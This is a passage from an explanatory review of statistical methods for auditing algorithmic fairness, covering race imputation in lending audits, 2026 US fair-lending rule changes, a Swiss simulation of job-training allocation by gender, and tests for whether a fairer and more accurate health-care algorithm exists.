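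McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina voters, whose race is on record. The gap in Democratic registration between Black and White voters was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular existing estimator gave an estimate of 24.1 points, and BIRDiE gave 48.5. This is strong evidence that the standard method can miss most of a disparity. However, voters choose their own party, while a lender may see an applicant's name before making a decision, so the test cannot show how well the surname assumption would hold in mortgage lending. The researchers also applied BIRDiE to federal tax data and found that Black and Hispanic filers were much less likely than White and Asian filers to claim the mortgage interest deduction. Differences in home ownership did not fully explain this.

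*ℓBISG* (2026) improves the race predictions that go into such estimates by replacing the census table of surnames by race with lists of names typical of particular groups. This extends the method to groups that the census does not tabulate. BIRDiE can use the resulting race probabilities but still relies on the surname assumption.

### Fair-lending rules in late 2026

Predicted race has mattered most in disparate impact cases, where a regulator compares outcomes across groups and need not prove intent. Regulation B recognised such claims from 1977 under an "effects test". Under this test, a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful unless it met a business need that a less discriminatory practice could not meet as well.

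The CFPB abolished the effects test in a rule that it published on 22 April 2026 and that took effect on 21 July. The rule keeps the ban on disparate treatment but states that ECOA does not recognise the effects test, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability*. It follows an executive order of April 2025 that told agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement. NCLC, which opposes the rule, explains this background in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

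The CFPB had already told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission ended its own disparate-impact enforcement in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

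The rule matters most for loans where race is not recorded. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (May 2026) noted that mortgage lenders still faced disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and state law. It forecast the largest effects in credit cards, personal loans and car finance, the markets where auditors have to predict race.

Both the federal rule and a state rule that takes the opposite approach are now being challenged in court. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts, according to an announcement from the plaintiffs' lawyers (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This was the second suit over the federal rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase'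 Fair Lending Rules*. In September the Mortgage Bankers Association had asked another federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

None of the CFPB rule's main amendments addresses predicting race, but a regulator that looks only for direct evidence of intent has little use for such predictions. Insurance regulators may have more use for them. Xin and colleagues report that Colorado's draft testing framework and a New York circular letter both raise the possibility of inferring race when insurers have no record of it. They warn these regulators against treating predicted race as a neutral substitute for actual race.

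## Job training in Switzerland: forecasting a policy's effect on the gender gap

An employment office that is only considering an algorithm has no decisions to audit yet. Australia, the Netherlands and Flanders already use statistical models to predict which newly unemployed people are likely to stay out of work, and Austria has piloted one. Germany still relies on caseworkers, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). The models' predictions can influence who gets a place on a training course. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) forecasts how such an algorithm would change the gap in long-term unemployment between women and men. In its Swiss data, the long-term unemployment rate was 43.6% for women and 39.7% for men, a gap of 3.9 percentage points.

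### Fair predictions and fair outcomes

Many fairness methods constrain a model's risk score. Statistical parity requires the model to flag the same share of women as of men. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, meaning that the model flags the same share of women and men among those who do become long-term unemployed. An auditor can check both conditions before deployment, but they don't determine who ends up in work, because that also depends on how the employment office uses the score. Some offices give priority to people at the highest risk, while others consider them hopeless cases and offer them little. If the model overestimates women's risk, women would get more training places under the first policy and fewer under the second.

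Alan Mishler and Niccolò Dalmasso showed in 2022 that a model with equal error rates in its training data will no longer have equal error rates once its scores change decisions, and so change outcomes. Zezulka and Genin therefore compare today's gap in outcomes with the gap they expect after deployment.

### Computing the later gap from earlier data

Let $A$ be a person's sex, $X$ the other recorded characteristics, $D$ the programme (which may be none) and $Y=1$ long-term unemployment. The forecast rate for each sex is

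$$P_{\text{post}}(Y=1 \mid A) = \sum_{x,d} P_{\text{pre}}(Y=1 \mid A,x,d)\; P_{\text{pre}}(x \mid A)\; P_{\text{post}}(d \mid A,x).$$

The auditor gets the first two factors from existing records and works out the last one from the proposed rule. Suppose 40% of unemployed women have weak work histories. Their risk of long-term unemployment is 60% without a course and 45% with one, while other women's risks are 30% and 25%. Caseworkers now give a course to 10% of each group, so 41.1% of the women become long-term unemployed. A new rule would reserve the same number of places for women with weak histories, which is enough for a quarter of them. The forecast under this rule is $0.4 \times (0.75 \times 60 + 0.25 \times 45) + 0.6 \times 30$, or 40.5%.

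Zezulka and Genin proved that the formula is correct under five conditions:

- **Consistency:** the recorded outcome is the person's potential outcome under the programme they actually received.
- **Unconfoundedness:** this assumption holds both before and after deployment.
- **No unprecedented decisions:** the new rule never gives a programme to a type of person who had no chance of it before.
- **Stable effects:** each programme works as well as before for people with the same characteristics.
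- **No feedback:** the mix of people who register as unemployed stays the same.

A shortage of places changes who gets which programme, but it doesn't by itself violate any of these conditions. The auditor can allow for it by simulating the queue. But if the office responds by adding places, the programmes' effects may change. New teachers may be less experienced, or a course may help its graduates mainly by letting them take jobs that other applicants would have got.

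If caseworkers ignore the score completely, the forecast will be wrong even if all five conditions hold, because the auditor has assumed an allocation that never happens. If they override it selectively, based on impressions they don't record, unconfoundedness fails after deployment.

Swiss caseworkers have ignored such a system before. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) evaluated a pilot in which a random half of the caseworkers in several offices received reports with statistical advice on which programme to choose, but kept full discretion. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, caseworkers never analysed the report for nearly two thirds of jobseekers (*Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*).

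### The data and the programme effects

The administrative data cover 100,120 people aged 24 to 55 who registered as unemployed in 2003. Zezulka and Genin kept the German-speaking cantons and removed people who found work before a caseworker could have assigned them to a programme, since counting them would have made "no programme" look too effective. They trained the models on half of the remaining 64,296 people and simulated the policies on the other half. Long-term unemployment means twelve months without work after the programme's start, or after an estimated start date for people who had no programme.

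The researchers estimated each person's risk under all seven options, including no programme. They first calculated the doubly robust score used in the 401(k) study for each option. To make unconfoundedness more plausible, they included data on the caseworkers and their assessments of clients. A single person's score is very noisy, so they then trained a random forest to predict the scores from people's characteristics, which averages the scores of similar people.

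On average, vocational and computer courses each lowered the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points, and language courses by about 5. Job-search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3 points. The most effective courses were also among the smallest. For the 32,148 people in the simulation, there were 869 places in vocational and computer courses, compared with 5,868 in job-search programmes.

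### The simulated rules

Each simulated policy combines a risk score, a queue and a way of choosing programmes:

1. A logistic regression predicts long-term unemployment from data available at registration, including sex. One version has no fairness constraint, one approximates statistical parity and one approximates equal opportunity. All three are right about 64% of the time.
2. The score determines the order of the queue. The Flemish rule puts the highest risks first. The Austrian rule starts with people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk, then takes everyone else in random order.
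3. Each person in turn gets either the available programme with the best estimated effect or a random available one. These represent caseworkers who are very good at choosing programmes and caseworkers who choose blindly.
4. Averaging people's estimated risks under their assigned programmes gives the forecast for each sex.

The table shows the overall rate of long-term unemployment and, in brackets, the number of percentage points by which women's rate exceeds men's.

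| Queue and choice of programme | Constraint on the score | Current places | Five times as many places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual decisions | | 41.4% (3.9) | |
| Flemish, best programme | None | 38.6% (3.2) | 34.6% (0.9) |
| | Statistical parity | 38.6% (3.9) | 34.5% (2.6) |
| | Equal opportunity | 38.6% (4.1) | 34.5% (3.0) |
| Flemish, random programme | None | 40.0% (3.6) | 38.3% (2.2) |
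| | Statistical parity | 40.0% (3.9) | 38.3% (2.9) |
| | Equal opportunity | 40.0% (4.0) | 38.3% (3.1) |
| Austrian, best programme | None | 38.6% (3.4) | 34.6% (1.2) |
| | Statistical parity | 38.6% (3.8) | 34.6% (2.6) |
| | Equal opportunity | 38.6% (3.9) | 34.6% (2.9) |
| Austrian, random programme | None | 40.2% (3.7) | 38.3% (2.4) |
| | Statistical parity | 40.2% (4.0) | 38.4% (3.0) |
| | Equal opportunity | 40.2% (4.0) | 38.4% (3.2) |

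In every combination, the unconstrained score leaves the smallest gender gap. With the current number of places, the differences are under one point, and Zezulka and Genin did not account for uncertainty in the estimated effects. The differences are larger with five times as many places, but those forecasts also depend more on the effects staying stable.

According to the abstract, the constraints also undermine efforts to lower overall unemployment. The published tables don't support this. Overall unemployment rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, though the constraints do change who benefits. With the Flemish queue, the best programmes and five times as many places, equal opportunity raises women's unemployment rate from 35.1% to 36.2% and lowers men's from 34.2% to 33.2%.

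Defenders of the Austrian service argue that helping people with middling prospects is more cost-effective, but in these simulations, prioritising that group never achieves a lower overall rate than the Flemish rule. Choosing the right programme for each person matters much more than deciding who gets a place first.

The forecast improvement on caseworkers' decisions, from 41.4% to 38.6%, or about 900 people, is less certain than the comparisons between rules. Caseworkers had already filled all 8,363 programme places, so better matching would have to improve the average result of each place by about 11 percentage points. That is possible if effects vary widely, but the simulation may exaggerate the gain. The 41.4% is a recorded outcome, while the other figures are averages of model predictions. The simulation also uses the same estimates to assign people to programmes and to forecast the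 results, so it tends to place people in programmes whose benefits the model has overestimated.

### Why the constrained rules did worse

The unconstrained model flags women at a rate 11.6 percentage points higher than men, and its scores are roughly calibrated for both groups. The constraints lower women's scores towards men's, so the model underestimates women's risk and they move back in the queue. Men and women then get similar numbers of places on the effective courses and improve by similar amounts, so the gender gap remains.

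In this invented example, four people compete for two places on a course. The adjustment subtracts 12.5 points from women's scores and adds 12.5 to men's, which makes the average score 62.5 for both groups.

| | Risk without the course | Risk with the course | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 60% | 67.5 |
| Beth | 70% | 50% | 57.5 |
| Carl | 60% | 50% | 72.5 |
| David | 40% | 35% | 52.5 |

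Without any courses, the average risk is 75% for women and 50% for men. Under the original scores, Anna and Beth take courses, which lowers women's average risk to 55% and leaves a gap of 5 points. Under the adjusted scores, Carl and Anna take them instead. Beth, whose risk would have fallen by 20 points, loses her place to Carl, whose risk falls by 10. The gap is then 20 points, and the overall risk is 55% instead of 52.5%.

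If Carl also gained 20 points, the overall risk would be 52.5% under either set of scores, but the gap would stay at 25 points with the adjusted scores. This case is closer to the Swiss forecast, where the constraints barely affected the total.

Equalising access to programmes reduces employment only slightly when places are unlimited. Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, used the same Swiss data to design simple assignment rules that depend less on sex and nationality. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between these characteristics and the assigned programme fell from 0.27 to 0.08, while people still worked an average of 17.9 of the following 31 months. But the rules gave everybody a programme, so giving one person a place did not take one from anyone else. Caseworkers had assigned only about a quarter of people to a programme.

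Zezulka and Genin do not claim that fairness constraints always backfire. The best rule in their simulations also uses sex as an input, which may not be an option in practice. The Flemish service no longer includes such attributes because of privacy rules.

### Choosing the fairest efficient policy

A fairness constraint can leave both groups worse off. To rule this out, Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, consider only Pareto-optimal policies, meaning those that no available alternative could improve for one group without harming the other. They then choose the fairest of these. If $W_1(\pi)$ and $W_0(\pi)$ are the average gains of the disadvantaged and advantaged groups under policy $\pi$, each Pareto-optimal policy maximises

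$$\alpha W_1(\pi) + (1-\alpha)W_0(\pi)$$

for some weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The computer finds the highest achievable value for each of many weights, using doubly robust scores and cross-fitting to estimate the gains. It keeps every policy that comes within a small tolerance of the maximum for at least one weight, then picks the one with the lowest unfairness. The policymaker chooses how to measure unfairness but doesn't have to set $\alpha$.

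In the four-person example, training nobody would give both groups a gain of zero, but it is not Pareto optimal because it leaves two places unused. Training Anna and David isn't Pareto optimal either, because replacing David with Carl would help men more without reducing the women's gain. Three options remain: both women, both men, or Carl and one of the women. If unfairness is measured as the gap in outcomes, the method selects both women. If it is measured as the difference between the shares of men and women trained, the method selects Carl and one woman, which leaves a 20-point gap in outcomes. An employment service that wants to close that gap therefore has to choose a measure based on outcomes.

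Viviano and Bradic applied the method to 335 student applicants for an entrepreneurship programme, 26% of them women, with at most 150 places. The outcome was whether a student later worked in the start-up. These are the results for one set of student characteristics:

| Policy | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average outcome | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| Highest average outcome, ignoring sex, with women gaining at least as much as men | 33.1% | 26.5% |
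| Pareto-optimal policy with the most equal selection rates | 43.3% | 20.8% |

The constraint in the second row made both sexes worse off. The option the method selected greatly helped women but hurt men, and because most applicants were men, the overall average fell from about 30% to 27%. These estimates are also imprecise because the data include fewer than 90 women.

### Evaluations of systems in use

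Recent evaluations of real employment algorithms have mostly examined predictions or selections. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) tested the Austrian model on records of young jobseekers in Vienna and found that it misclassified more than 30% of them. The model tended to wrongly place women in the group with good prospects, which would have received less support. Most of the corrections tried in the study reduced this bias with little loss of performance, but the study did not estimate how the extra support would have affected employment. Austria's data protection authority had banned the system in 2020. The employment service won its first appeal, and the case was still before the Supreme Administrative Court when the study appeared.

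Barcelona's employment agency uses commercial software to search for candidates, and its staff then draw up shortlists for employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Men and women had similar results overall, but for mid-salary jobs women's shortlisting rate was 79% of men's. The agency doesn't systematically record what happens after shortlisting, so it lacks the outcome data a forecast like the Swiss one would need.

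The best evidence on outcomes comes from a different Swiss system, which recommends a canton for each newly recognised refugee. In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 2,000 refugee cases, each a person or a family, either the algorithm's recommendation or one that imitated the usual procedure. Placement officers did not know which they were seeing, and they followed 97% of the recommendations. Both groups had identical quotas for each canton, so the algorithm could not raise employment by sending more people to cantons with more jobs. Over three years, it raised the share of months in employment by 2.2 percentage points, from a baseline of 22.3%.

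The trial also shows how a forecast can fail when effects change over time. The first models were trained on data from before the Covid-19 pandemic and predicted gains for every cohort. Refugees placed in 2020 and 2021 had no detectable gain, while those placed in 2022 and 2023 gained 3.9 points.

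## Health-care programmes: testing whether a fairer algorithm exists

The Swiss simulation compared a few proposed rules. A regulator or court may ask more broadly whether any available algorithm would be fairer without being less accurate. The best-known case involves an American hospital that used a commercial algorithm to give patients risk scores and automatically enrolled the top 3% in a programme of extra care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted the cost of care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

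An invented clinic with 50 places shows how this happens:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with high need | 40 | 60 |
| Patients with low need | 60 | 40 |
| Cost of a high-need patient (dollars) | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Cost of a low-need patient (dollars) | 2,000 | 1,500 |

An algorithm that predicts cost perfectly enrols all 40 high-need White patients before any Black patient, so Black patients get 10 of the 50 places. If the clinic instead drew lots among everyone with high need, Black patients would get 30 places on average.

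### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Suppose a hospital can choose between four algorithms, each of which wrongly enrols some patients and wrongly leaves out others:

| Algorithm | Errors, White patients | Errors, Black patients | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| 2 | 15% | 25% | 10 |
| 3 | 18% | 22% | 4 |
| 4 | 24% | 24% | 0 |

An algorithm is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if the hospital cannot do better than it on one of these three measures without doing worse on another. All four algorithms except Algorithm 1 are on the frontier. Algorithm 2 makes fewer errors than Algorithm 1 in both groups and has the same gap.

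On a graph with White patients' errors on the horizontal axis and Black patients' errors on the vertical axis, algorithms with equal errors for both groups lie on the diagonal. The frontier starts at Algorithm 2, runs down and to the right to Algorithm 3, then turns upwards to meet the diagonal at Algorithm 4. The hospital can reach points between two algorithms by choosing between them at random. From Algorithm 3 to Algorithm 4, both groups' errors rise as the gap between them closes.

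Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Design*, characterised this frontier and showed that making both groups worse off for the sake of fairness is justified only if the inputs are "group skewed". The inputs in the example are group skewed because the algorithm with the fewest errors for White patients (2) and the one with the fewest for Black patients (3) both make more errors about Black patients than about White patients.

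### Estimating the frontier

A hospital has endless possible algorithms, so the auditor finds the frontier by weighting the three measures (White patients' errors, Black patients' errors and the gap between them) and looking for the lowest weighted total. Algorithm 2 has the lowest total if only White patients' errors count. Algorithm 3 has the lowest with weights of 0.4 on White and 0.6 on Black patients' errors, and Algorithm 4 has the lowest with equal weights on the two groups' errors and a weight of 2 on the gap.

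For a given set of weights, let $L_1$ be a patient's weighted loss if the hospital enrols them and $L_0$ the loss if it does not, scaled so that the average over all patients is the weighted total. Let $\lambda_1(X)$ and $\lambda_0(X)$ be the average losses among patients with characteristics $X$. The best algorithm enrols patients for whom $\lambda_1(X)$ is smaller, so the lowest achievable total is

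$$V = E\big[\min\{\lambda_0(X),\,\lambda_1(X)\}\big].$$

The nuisance functions are $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$, which depend on how likely such patients are to need the programme and to belong to each group. Putting estimates of these functions into the formula makes the frontier look better than it is, because the smaller of two noisy estimates tends to be too low. The remedy is to use cross-fitted functions only to choose each patient's decision, then average the losses those decisions would actually cause.

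As with the limits in the Paxlovid and lending audits, errors in the fitted functions then matter mostly near ties, where a wrong decision raises the error rate only slightly. If 51% of patients of some type need the programme and the model estimates 49%, the algorithm leaves them all out, which is wrong for 51% of them instead of 49%.

This fails when many patients are close to a tie. Enrolling a large group of similar patients might lower White patients' error rate by 1 point and raise Black patients' by 1 point. If the two error rates are weighted equally, the total is the same whether or not the group is enrolled, but the two choices are at different points on the frontier, and a small change in the data can move the estimate from one to the other. The theory therefore assumes that near-ties are uncommon. Characteristics that take only a few values can leave many patients tied at once,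 and Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, suggest adding a little random noise to those characteristics.

The first version of that paper inserted the fitted functions directly and needed limits on their complexity. In a 2025 revision, Liu and Molinari proposed a debiased machine-learning estimator instead. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extended it to outcomes that are on record for only some people. If $Z=1$ for patients with a recorded outcome, $\pi(X)$ is the probability of having one and $d$ is the decision chosen for the patient, each patient contributes

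$$\lambda_d(X) + \frac{Z}{\pi(X)}\big(L_d-\lambda_d(X)\big).$$

This has the same structure as the doubly robust score from the 401(k) study. It requires that patients with the same characteristics be equally likely to have a recorded outcome, whatever that outcome is. The models' errors must also shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

### Two tests based on the frontier

An algorithm is on the frontier if some set of weights on the two error rates makes it the best choice. Liu and Molinari test this by calculating how far the existing algorithm's weighted total exceeds the lowest achievable total, and finding the weights that make this excess smallest. For Algorithm 1, with weights that sum to 1, the smallest excess is 5 points. Its total is therefore above the minimum under any such weights, so a better algorithm exists.

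If the existing algorithm is on the frontier, it is itself the best algorithm for some weights. The test then compares the algorithm with itself, and the usual normal approximation fails because almost no sampling noise is left. The researchers restore some noise by tossing a coin for each person to decide whether that person counts 1.5 times in one of the two totals and 0.5 times in the other, or the reverse. This gives the test the right rate of false alarms but makes it less likely to detect modest improvements.

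The other test is for whether the hospital should withhold group identity from the algorithm. Liang and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, withholding it makes every point on the frontier worse if and only if the best algorithm for each group has a lower error rate for that group than for the other. The auditor multiplies the two algorithms' signed gaps (White minus Black error rate) and tests whether the product is negative. For Algorithms 2 and 3 it is $(-10)\times(-4)=40$, so withholding race might be reasonable, depending on how much the hospital values fairness. If the best algorithm for Black patients instead had error rates of 26% for White and 20% for Black patients, the product would be −60, and a hospital that cared only about these three measures should not withhold race. Using race could still be unlawful as disparate treatment.

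The working-paper version, Molinari (2025), applies the estimator to algorithms for hospital care management. It finds alternatives on the frontier that are both fairer and more accurate.

### A simpler test with split samples

Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, do not estimate the frontier. They look for one better algorithm and check it on new data:

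1. Divide the patients at random into two halves.
2. Use one half to build a candidate algorithm by any method.
3. On the other half, test whether the candidate is more accurate for Black patients, more accurate for White patients and fairer. The p-value for the whole comparison is the largest of the three.
4. Repeat with new splits and take the median p-value. Reject the hypothesis that no improvement exists, at the 5% level, if the median is below 2.5%.

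The threshold is stricter to account for repeating the test. If each split gives a false rejection 2.5% of the time, half or more of the splits will do so at most 5% of the time. Repetition also makes cheating harder. An analyst who ran a single-split test ten times and reported the best result would have a 40% chance of a false rejection if the tries were independent. With seven splits and the median rule, at least four splits have to reject.

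Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to the hospital from the 2019 study, with data on 43,202 White and 5,582 Black patients. Their candidate was a random forest that predicted how many active chronic illnesses a patient would have in the following year. It used 149 characteristics but not race, and it enrolled about 3% of patients, as the hospital did. They measured accuracy by the average number of illnesses among enrolled patients in each group, and unfairness by the gap between those averages. These are means over the seven splits:

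| | Hospital's algorithm | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses per enrolled Black patient | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Illnesses per enrolled White patient | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Gap | 1.4 | 0.25 |

Under the hospital's algorithm, enrolled Black patients were sicker than enrolled White patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to be enrolled. The candidate algorithm selected sicker patients in both groups and nearly closed the gap. The median p-value was 0.0001. Linear regression and the lasso gave almost the same results, as did a check using illnesses in the year of enrolment, which the programme had less time to affect.

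The test can also measure how large an improvement the data support. The hospital could have cut the gap by 64% without losing accuracy for either group. Alternatively, the data supported an accuracy gain of up to 9% for both groups with no loss of fairness.

Unlike the frontier tests, this test allows limits on the algorithm, such as a fixed number of programme places, and does not require the fitted models to converge at any particular rate. If the candidate algorithm is poor, the test is less likely to reject, but a rejection is no less trustworthy. The frontier tests consider every possible algorithm that uses the same inputs, so they don't depend on how well the auditor searches for a good one, but they rely on the assumptions about model errors and ties.

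The fairness measure in this application compares how sick each group's enrolled patients are, but not how many patients each group has enrolled. In the invented clinic, the cost-based algorithm enrols only high-need patients, so the measured gap between groups is zero even though Black patients get 10 places instead of 30.

### What the tests can establish in court

The tests address the last step of an American disparate impact case. Even if the organisation has shown that its practice serves a legitimate need, the challenger can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need equally well. A rejection is strong evidence that, on the chosen measures, a better algorithm exists. Auerbach and colleagues' test produces a different candidate from each split of the data, so it does not identify a single replacement. To obtain one, they recommend applying the same method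 to all the data.

A failure to reject is harder to interpret, because it can mean that no better algorithm exists, that there are too few data to confirm one, or that the auditor's method did not find one. It therefore does not prove that the organisation's algorithm is the fairest available.

Courts also disagree about whether the size of a disparity matters. According to a 2017 review of employment cases that Auerbach and colleagues cite, six federal appeals courts consider practical significance, three oppose considering it and three have no clear precedent. The 64% figure would help a challenger in the six courts that consider it.

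In January 2025, Auerbach and colleagues suggested that the federal health department could use their test on hospitals that receive federal money. The April 2025 executive order against disparate-impact enforcement makes that unlikely for now. The tests may be more useful in employment, where Congress wrote the rule on alternative practices into law in 1991 and individuals can sue.

### When outcomes are missing

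A challenger may have to prove that an alternative exists when many outcomes are missing for unknown reasons. Liu and colleagues found a way to do this for yes-or-no outcomes, with accuracy measured as the share of correct decisions and fairness as the gap in selection rates between two groups. The auditor assumes that the existing algorithm was right about everyone whose outcome is missing. If an alternative still makes fewer errors in both groups, and its gap in selection rates is no larger, it is better whatever the missing outcomes are.

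Suppose a hospital leaves 100 similar patients out of a programme. Of these, 55 are known to have needed it, 15 are known not to have needed it, and the other 30 are unknown. The worst case for enrolling all 100 instead is that none of the 30 needed it. Enrolling them would then be wrong for 45 patients, while leaving them out is wrong for 55, so enrolling them would lower the error rate in this group by at least 10 percentage points. If only 45 were known to have needed the programme, with 15 known not to and 40 unknown, enrolling everyone could be wrong for 55, and the auditor could not guarantee any gain.

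Liu and colleagues proved that if the existing algorithm fails this test, a single alternative improves accuracy for both groups, whatever the missing outcomes are. The October 2026 draft does not yet apply the test to data, and the method for calculating the uncertainty of this worst-case test is unfinished.

### Audits with few verified records

Sometimes outcomes are missing because checking them takes a lot of work. A hospital might have 48,784 patient records but enough staff to review only 500 by hand. The auditor can choose those 500 at random, so the condition on missing outcomes holds by design and $\pi(X)$ is known.

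A semi-supervised audit uses both the reviewed and the unreviewed records. A model predicts the outcome for every patient, and the reviewed records correct its average error. If $n$ of $N$ records are reviewed, the outcome has variance $\sigma^2$ and the model explains a share $R^2$ of it, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-R^2}{n}+\frac{R^2}{N}\right),$$

compared with $\sigma^2/n$ from the reviewed records alone. The table applies this to the gap in need between Black and White patients, assuming that 30% of each group need the programme, that $R^2$ is 0.75 and that the groups are the same size as in the hospital data.

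| Records reviewed | Standard error, reviewed records only | Standard error, with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 6.4 points | 3.3 points |
| 250 from each group | 4.1 points | 2.1 points |

The predictions halve the standard error in both rows. Reviewing equal numbers from each group helps almost as much, because a random sample of 500 would include only about 57 Black patients. To estimate error rates, the auditor can replace the missing outcomes with the corrected predictions, as in the child welfare audits.

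The model adds almost no precision if its $R^2$ is close to zero, and it would increase the standard error if it predicted worse than a simple average. A bad model does not bias the estimate, because the review probabilities are known. It can do so, however, if staff choose which records to review, for example because a file looks suspicious, and do not record why.

### Disparities in the data themselves

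An auditor can also look for disparities before anyone trains an algorithm. In the invented clinic, Black patients cost less than White patients with equal need, by $2,000 if their need is high and $500 if it is low. Averaged over all 200 patients, the difference is $1,250. This gap doesn't appear in the overall average costs, which are $5,400 for Black patients and $5,200 for White patients.

When there are many characteristics, the auditor can estimate this difference using the doubly robust score or targeted maximum likelihood, with group membership in place of the treatment. The usual conditions on overlap and model errors apply.

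Adjusting for need can also make the estimate more precise. If costs have a standard deviation of $1,000 among patients of the same race and need, the standard error is about $520 for the raw gap and about $150 for the adjusted gap. Unlike the raw gap, the adjusted gap compares patients with the same need, so it shows why cost is a poor substitute for need.

### Taking the outcome as given

All the tests for a better algorithm use the auditor's definition of accuracy, and the fault in the 2019 case was a wrong definition. If the invented clinic defines accuracy as the average cost of enrolled patients, its algorithm is already perfect by that measure, because no other choice of patients could raise the average for either group.

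The same problem appears in the real hospital's data. When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by cost and kept illnesses as the measure of fairness, they no longer found a significant improvement. (They word this result the other way round, but their null hypothesis is that no improvement exists.) A hospital could therefore defend the algorithm by arguing that it was meant to find expensive patients.

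One reply is that the law deals with this at an earlier step, when the hospital must show that its aim is legitimate and that the algorithm serves it. Predicting cost may be a reasonable aim for a budget, but it is hard to justify for a programme meant for the sickest patients. The tests at least require both sides to state which outcome they mean. Auerbach and colleagues' method can also handle several measures at once, so a challenger could look for an algorithm that is fairer by more than one definition.

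Another reply is to test the outcome itself, by comparing costs among equally sick patients as above. That requires a better measure of need, and recorded illnesses are an imperfect one because they depend on who gets a diagnosis. Suppose doctors had recorded 90% of White patients' illnesses but only 80% of Black patients'. Under the candidate algorithm, enrolled Black patients would then actually have 9.5 illnesses and enrolled White patients 8.2, a gap of 1.3 instead of 0.25. The candidate would still be fairer than the hospital's algorithm, whose true gap would be about 2.5, but Black patients would have to be sicker than White patients to get a place.
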